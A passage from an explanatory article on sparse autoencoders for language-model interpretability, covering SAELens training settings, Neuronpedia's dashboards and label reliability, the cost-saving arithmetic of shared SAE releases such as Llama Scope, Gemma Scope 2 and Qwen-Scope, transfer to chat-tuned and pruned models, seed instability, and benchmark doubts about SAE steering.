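PyPI's *SAE Lens* page lists Bloom and David Chanin as maintainers of earlier versions. By January 2026 Chanin was the active developer, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026).

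### Training and publishing an SAE

A user first picks a model, a hook and a body of text, then the SAE's architecture and width. The developers currently recommend three architectures, including BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK. BatchTopK works like TopK, but fixes the average number of active latents across a batch rather than the number on each token. SAELens saves the trained SAE as a JumpReLU SAE, much as Llama Scope's team did with its own SAEs. Matryoshka BatchTopK also trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, which reduces feature absorption but makes training slower.

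The third is JumpReLU itself. SAELens offers two sparsity losses for it, one from Google DeepMind, which works best with at least 2 billion tokens, and an easier one from Anthropic. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that SAEs trained with Anthropic's loss seem to beat BatchTopK at detecting concepts when L0 is high. The developers class plain ReLU, TopK and gated SAEs as legacy designs. They reserve matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and can be 10 to 100 times slower, for research on SAEs themselves.

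The main settings, with the values from the example in SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, are these:

| Setting | What it controls | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| `hook_name` | The site | MLP output of a one-layer model |
| `d_in` | Length of the activation vector, which must match the site | 1,024 |
| `d_sae` | Number of latents | 16,384 |
| `l1_coefficient` (`k` for the TopK family) | Sparsity | 5 |
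| `lr` | Learning rate | 0.00005, falling over the last 20% of steps |
| `context_size` | Tokens in each text | 256 |
| `training_tokens` | Length of the run | 123 million |

These values suit a toy model. For a real model, the developers suggest starting from a published SAE's configuration file, and say that a decent SAE usually takes a matter of hours to train on one A100. They also warn that training in bfloat16, a 2-byte number format, often goes badly for reasons they don't understand. Llama Scope used bfloat16 throughout, so it can work, but it's worth comparing the results with a run in another format.

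During training, SAELens can log L0, reconstruction error, explained variance and dead latents. Bloom considers a histogram of how often each latent activates one of the most important checks. In a healthy SAE, most latents activate on 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 tokens. A spike of dead latents at the far left is a sign that the sparsity penalty is too strong. Raising the penalty gradually at the start of training often helps.

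Overly dense latents, those active on more than about 1 in 100 tokens, appear at the right. A few are normal, such as one for tokens that begin with a space. Having many is a problem that is hard to see in the summary figures, because dense latents greatly improve reconstruction but are usually uninterpretable. Bloom's earlier runs had deceptively good statistics for this reason.

He et al. aimed for fewer than 2% of latents to be active on more than 10% of tokens. Their own SAEs were certain to meet this target because they average 50 active latents per token. At that average, at most 500 latents can each be active on a tenth of tokens, which is about 1.5% of the 32,768 in the dictionary. Bloom's stricter cut-off is more informative at this level of sparsity.

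To publish, the user passes the finished SAEs to `upload_saes_to_huggingface`, preferably naming each folder after the SAE's hook so that others know where the SAE belongs. Anyone can then load them by the repository's name.

### Neuronpedia

Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for GPT-2 Small's neurons. It became a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons and a language model scored them. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), Lin reports that players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game served only one narrow research question. In early 2024 Lin closed it and, with direction from Bloom, refocused the site on tools for researchers.

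Lin released Neuronpedia's code on 31 March 2025, along with over 4 TB of data covering 11 models, more than 60 million latents and other units, and over 50 million explanations. A group can now run its own copy with its own model and SAEs and keep it private, which suits people who want dashboards for unpublished work.

Each latent's dashboard shows its label, the texts that activate it most, the tokens it promotes and suppresses, and its density, which is the share of tokens that activate it. Users can type in new text to see whether the latent activates. They can also search for latents whose labels resemble a phrase, or run a text through the model to list the latents it activates most strongly. This second search can hide the start-of-text token and filter out dense latents, which would otherwise crowd the results.

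Users can steer the model by shifting its activations along a latent's direction as it generates text, and see how the output changes. This tests the latent's effect on the output, which the example texts can't show, because a latent that activates on a topic won't necessarily steer the model towards it.

All of this data is available through a public API. The server limits request rates, so the bulk files listed in Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* are a better source for anyone who needs thousands of latents. The exports don't cover every SAE, but the team can usually prepare a missing export within 48 hours.

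### How far to trust a label

According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* page, a second model call scores some of the site's automated labels out of 100, and users can vote on labels or add their own.

Two models can label the same latent differently. For latent 5086 in Bloom's layer-4 SAE, GPT-3.5 Turbo's label on Neuronpedia is about the letter "L" followed by a single-digit number, while GPT-4o-mini's is about the letter "L" in various contexts. The labels differ on whether the latent should activate on "L" in ordinary prose, so a user can test them by typing in a few examples. Newer models sometimes agree closely. On Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both connected one layer-15 Llama Scope latent with scooters, skateboards and similar small vehicles. Such agreement is weaker evidence for a label than it appears when both models have seen the same kind of top examples.

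Those examples are a small and unusual sample. Neuronpedia built the Llama Scope dashboards from 24,576 texts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A latent with a density of 0.050%, like number 2446, activates on roughly 1,570 of those tokens. A labeller that reads the top 20 examples sees just over 1% of those activations, all of them the strongest. If the latent responds to dollar amounts at full strength and to any number at half strength, the label will mention only dollars. The short texts also can't show how a latent behaves hundreds of tokens into a document, although the SAE was trained on contexts of 1,024 tokens.

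A better test includes text that fits only part of the label. For "numeric values and dollar amounts", a user might try "$40", "forty dollars", "40 kilometres" and "page 40", then some text with no numbers. The results show which half of the label the latent responds to and whether it also responds to something the label omits.

The labelling method adds its own uncertainty. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), Neuronpedia's developers call many of the method's settings "vibes-based", including the prompt's wording and the choice of data to show the model. They also note that labelling with a frontier model is expensive and that scoring costs even more.

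### Choosing among SAEs

SAEBench, a test suite by Karvonen and colleagues, helps compare SAEs for the same model. Its tests measure, among other things, how well a few latents detect a concept, how often absorption makes a latent miss cases, and how well removing latents erases one concept without affecting others. Neuronpedia hosts the SAEs from SAEBench and has a section for evaluations.

Someone choosing an SAE to build a detector should compare detection and absorption scores, while someone who plans to edit the model's behaviour should compare results on the removal tests. In both cases the SAEs should have a similar L0, because otherwise a difference in sparsity can be mistaken for a difference in design. SAEBench ranks SAEs on its own set of concepts, so users should still test the top two or three on their own data.

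Users can first narrow their choice of SAE by following the developer's advice. For example, Gemma Scope 2's residual-stream SAEs come in four widths, from 16,000 to 1 million latents, and Google generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000.

### Neuronpedia in 2026

Gemma Scope 2 is the largest SAE release on Neuronpedia with a published count. Google DeepMind trained SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and released the weights under a licence that permits reuse with credit (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). Neuronpedia hosts more than 64 million of the release's latents across ten models, counting base and chat versions separately. In January 2026, weeks after the weights came out, Chanin and colleagues were still uploading dashboards and labels for some of these latents.

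The same DeepMind team had by then deprioritized fundamental SAE research, as it wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. Others kept releasing SAEs, including Alibaba with Qwen Scope and Chanin with his own SAEs for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

Neuronpedia now runs its models on interp-engine, which Lin released as open source in August 2026. It reads and changes activations at 34 points that have the same names in every supported architecture, which should make wrong-site errors rarer. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reports over 40 times the throughput of Transformers on a large DeepSeek model. The team also compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other engines on more than 50 models and found errors in some of the other engines, so an SAE user can get wrong activations from a faulty library as well as from a wrong setting.

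The site's newest tools rely less on SAEs. In May 2026, Neuronpedia worked with Anthropic to add Natural Language Autoencoders, which are pairs of language models. The first model turns an activation vector into text, and the second estimates the original vector from that text. This method needs no dictionary of features, but the text can be wrong. Lin and Chanin gave SAE directions to the first model and sometimes got reasonable labels, though they don't know why this works. When they used the second model to score existing labels, the scores were almost always very bad.

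The Jacobian Lens, another Anthropic method, followed in July, and an improved version in October. The lens shows which concepts are present in a model's activations at each token. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* still lists SAEs first among the site's tools, followed by 8.6 million MLP neurons, the units the site began with.

Grants and donations pay for much of this work. Bloom's GPT-2 release came out of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, with money from Manifund's regranting programme and Lightspeed Grants. Neuronpedia lists Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters, and Lin has also thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Anthropic is also the source of several of the methods that the site features most prominently.

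## When a shared release saves the cost of training

A shared release saves money only if enough groups use it in place of training their own SAEs. Suppose N groups, counting the one that makes the release, would each spend C on training. If a fraction p of them can use the release instead, and hosting and labelling it costs H, total spending falls from NC to C + (1 − p)NC + H. The saving is

(pN − 1)C − H

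and the release breaks even once pN, the number of groups it serves, reaches 1 + H/C.

The table below applies this to three releases. It assumes that an A6000 costs $0.50 an hour, as it did for Bloom, and that an A100 costs $2 an hour. It also assumes that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations and that an A100 runs at 40% of its peak speed. H covers only labels, at $0.0005 each, which is roughly the price of 3,000 input tokens for GPT-4o-mini.

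| Release | C | H | Users needed | Saving with five users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-2 Small SAE, 25,000 latents | $1.50 | $12.50 | 10 | −$6.50 |
| Llama Scope, at 7,000 GPU-hours | $14,000 | $10,500 | 2 | $45,500 |
| A suite using 20% of GPT-3's compute, 50 million latents | $280,000 | $25,000 | 2 | $1.1 million |

For the GPT-2 SAE, the labels cost eight times as much as the training, and an hour of a researcher's time costs more than both. Hardly any group would have paid $280,000 to train its own version of the big suite, so sharing it saves less than it appears to. If only one group would have, N is 1 and the formula gives a loss of $25,000. Everyone else gains access to SAEs they could never have trained, but this doesn't count as a saving.

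The formula also assumes that each user would have trained the whole suite, but many need only one SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and each took about 12 hours on one A100, at a cost of $24. If each user saves only that $24, it takes about 1,000 users to match the $24,500 cost of Llama Scope. If each would also have spent a week of work worth $2,000 setting up the training, 13 users are enough, so for most users a release mainly saves labour.

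The formula reflects OpenMOSS's reason for sharing, which was to reduce redundant training, but not Google DeepMind's, which was to give outside researchers access. Decode Research helps by spreading H across many releases, which share one loader and one website.

### How often a release fits

Most suites are made for base models, but many users work with a chat-tuned model. Llama Scope's residual-stream SAEs also work on the chat-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, except at the last layer. In He et al.'s test on 4,000 chat histories, the 128K SAE at layer 15 raised the loss by 0.090, compared with 0.162 on the base model.

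The text changed along with the model, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the SAE fits the chat model better. An SAE's errors raise the loss less where the next token is easy to predict. Suppose an error lowers the correct token's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) by 1. The loss rises by 0.62 if the token had a probability of 50%, but by only 0.017 if it had a probability of 99%. He et al. likewise attribute the gap to chat tasks being more robust to the SAE's errors.

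A fairer test compares two SAEs inside the same chat model, one trained on the base model and one on the chat model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) ran this test on Dream-7B, a language model that generates text by diffusion instead of left to right. The two SAEs behaved similarly at five layers from 1 to 23 but diverged at layer 27, the deepest. Both results suggest that p is high for chat models except near the output.

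Transfer also depends on how much the tuning changed the model. SAEs for the base version of Mistral-7B work on its chat version, except on the fewer than 1% of tokens whose activation vectors are unusually long. Training an existing SAE on 5 million more tokens fixes those too, whereas training a new one takes 800 million. SAEs transfer less well from the first Gemma 2B to its chat version because the two models' weights differ by an unusually large amount. Before relying on a base SAE, a user can run the same text through both models and compare the activations, which takes minutes.

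Compressed models are another common case. Pruning shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned half the weights in the main blocks of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B using Wanda, which selects weights by their size and the size of their inputs. The original SAEs did almost as well as ones trained on the pruned models. On one measure of how well an SAE preserves the model's predictions, the original scored 0.852 and the retrained one 0.824.

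The pruning method matters, though. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested Google's released SAEs on Gemma 3 1B, where they leave 1.1% of the variance unexplained. Pruning half the weights with Wanda raised this to 2.4%. Simply removing the smallest weights raised it to 7.7% and reduced L0, the average number of active latents per token, from 11.4 to 4.5.

### Who reuses Llama Scope

Researchers still use Llama Scope two years after its release, mostly at layer 15. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) use it to match items across databases and formal languages, such as the same theorem in two proof assistants, in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*. They represent each item by its active latents and give rare latents more weight. They write that their method can use every release of this kind without any training.

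*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) steers the chat-tuned model with the layer-15 SAE, and *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) uses both widths at that layer. The two papers scale the same SAE differently, so their results may not be comparable. *Strength Controls* follows OpenMOSS's loading procedure, which rescales every decoder direction to length 1. *Compositional Literary Primitives* reports lengths from 0.87 to 2.14, apparently because it loads the stored weights without rescaling them. A steering strength of 5 would move the activation by 5 units with the rescaled directions and by 4.4 to 10.7 units with the stored ones, unless the user corrects for length.

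Some groups train their own SAEs even where Llama Scope covers the site. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares several SAE designs trained on the same data, which a single-recipe suite can't provide, so it trained them all on 500 million tokens at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B.

### New models, new seeds and specialised text

A suite of SAEs becomes less useful as newer models replace the one it was trained on, and Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024. An existing SAE can still reduce the cost of training one for another model. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map with an offset between the residual streams of a small and a large model, then used it to transfer an SAE's weights from the small model to the large one. Starting from these weights made training on the larger model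 up to 50% cheaper, which corresponds to a saving of up to about C/2 in the formula.

A harder problem for the "common language" that OpenMOSS hopes for is that SAEs trained from different random seeds can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on identical data and changed only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular). On an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, only 30% were shared. SAEs with TopK, which Llama Scope used, depended more on the seed than SAEs with ReLU.

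Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, so any one training run misses some interpretable latents that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Switching off latents that almost never reappeared did little harm to reconstruction or prediction, even when the team switched off four times as many of them as stable latents. The unstable latents also occupied much the same subspace in every run, as if each SAE had divided a common region differently. But these SAEs have 16,384 latents, and Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between runs shrinks as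 SAEs get larger, so the results may not hold for Llama Scope's 128K SAEs.

The latents an SAE learns depend partly on its random seed, so groups can count on discussing the same latents only if they use the same file, which is one reason to share SAEs. But Llama Scope has only one SAE for each position and width, so its users can't tell from the file whether a latent reflects the model or the seed. Anyone whose conclusion depends on one latent should train a second SAE with a different seed and look for the latent there, which costs tens of dollars at a single site. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind started every Gemma Scope SAE from the same seed, so when latents in different layers look alike, the shared seed may be part of the reason.

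Training on general text also does little to make an SAE learn specialised concepts. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far rarer than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. An SAE trained on web text could easily miss a concept that is common in radiology reports but rare on the web in the same way.

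Users in such fields may have to retrain, as OpenMOSS did with mathematical text for Llama Scope R1. Continuing from the released weights will probably take less compute than starting again, as it did for Mistral-7B. But the latents can change during the extra training, so the published labels need checking again.

Shared SAEs offer little for closed models, because an SAE is useless without the model's activations and companies that serve a model only through an API don't normally provide them. Outside researchers can develop methods on open models, but the company has to train and run the SAEs for its own models.

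### Who pays now

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, which also developed the language models it covers. It provides 544 SAEs, two for every layer of seven models, the largest of which has 35 billion parameters. The team presents them as development tools. In one example, a model answering in English switched to Chinese, and suppressing a single latent for Chinese text stopped it. The team also used latents to reduce such language switching during fine-tuning and to generate examples of endless repetition for reinforcement learning. A developer that needs SAEs for its own work has already spent C, so a release costs it only H and can be worthwhile with a single outside user.

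However, a developer's choices may not suit outsiders. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a separate set for the chat-tuned Qwen3 models a month after the Qwen-Scope paper appeared. It gives three reasons: Qwen-Scope's Qwen3 SAEs are for base models, cover only the residual stream, and were trained on private text. Without that text, outsiders also can't rerun the recipe with another seed. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) had trained its own SAEs for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B in January. Qwen-Scope includes neither size, so that group would have had to train them even if Qwen-Scope had been released earlier.

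Gaps in the documentation create more work for users. The Qwen team dropped activations with extremely large norms during training, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the team did not publish the threshold. Anyone measuring reconstruction has to guess which tokens to leave out. People can browse latents on Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page, but to test them on new text they have to ask Neuronpedia to enable it, because live testing requires a running copy of the language model.

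Goodfire, an interpretability company, released two SAEs in January 2025, one at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and one at layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* says the aim was to speed up interpretability research. The company also used these SAEs in Ember, its API for steering models. The 70B release widened access more, since few academic groups can run a model that large over the hundreds of millions of tokens needed to train an SAE. Goodfire closed its SAE demo and API in February 2026. Unlike projects that use downloaded weights, those built on a hosted service stop working when it closes.

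Goodfire has since moved to far larger models. Its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The compressed activations filled about 33 TB. Goodfire's engineers modified a fast inference server to copy activations out without slowing the model, then collected them in six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each. A more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken nearly a week.

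That is 480 GPU-hours, or about $1,400 at $3 an hour. Many laboratories could therefore afford the computing for one layer of a trillion-parameter model, but the engineering and the 80 GPUs are harder to obtain. Goodfire trained an SAE on the activations and used it to steer the model's reasoning, but did not announce a release of the weights in the post. If Goodfire shared them, others could use the SAE without repeating the engineering or paying for the training.

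### Whether the SAEs are worth having

A release that nobody needs saves nothing, however cheap it is to share. The sharpest doubts concern steering. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, scores how well a method pushes a model's answers towards a concept while keeping them fluent and relevant, on a scale from 0 to 2. SAEs did badly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that the benchmark had chosen the wrong latents. These are the scores for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using Gemma Scope:

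| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE, as AxBench ran it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as Arad and colleagues ran it, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, latents selected by effect on output | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues select latents by amplifying each one on a neutral prompt and checking whether the tokens that its direction promotes become more likely. This takes one pass through the model per latent. They report that selection improves scores two- to threefold, but part of that gain comes from other differences in their setup. Compared with their own run without selection, selection multiplies the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. Prompting, which needs no SAE, still scores about twice as high.

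"SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features" found that latents that clearly track the input rarely have a clear effect on the output, so Neuronpedia's labels are little help in choosing which latents to steer with.

For detecting a known concept, the alternatives again take little compute. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that logistic regression on the raw activations beats classifiers built on SAE latents, even with scarce or mislabelled data. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a dictionary for Gemma 3 4B without training, directly from the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores. With a few entries per concept, the dictionary kept 92–100% of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy.

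Korznikov and colleagues asked whether SAEs need to learn their directions. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside versions with some parts fixed at, or held close to, random values. The restricted versions scored close to the ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores on these tests therefore don't prove that an SAE has found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues call this a critique of the tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

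The version that came closest was only partly random. Its encoder could learn freely, and its decoder directions could move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A direction could therefore still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to its starting point. When the team froze the decoder completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6.

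On some tasks the learned directions clearly matter. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews a test in which researchers use a few latents to control how a model works out who received an object in a sentence. A frozen random decoder does markedly worse on this test than trained SAEs. In Yang and colleagues' matching task, Gemma Scope scored higher on every dataset than a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity. For matching theorems between the proof assistants Lean 4 and HOL Light, Gemma Scope scored 0.90, the raw activations 0.54 and the random dictionary 0.35, where 1 means that the right match always ranked first.

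Users can run the same check on their own task before committing to a release. If random directions do as well as the released ones, neither downloading nor training an SAE is worth the effort for that task.
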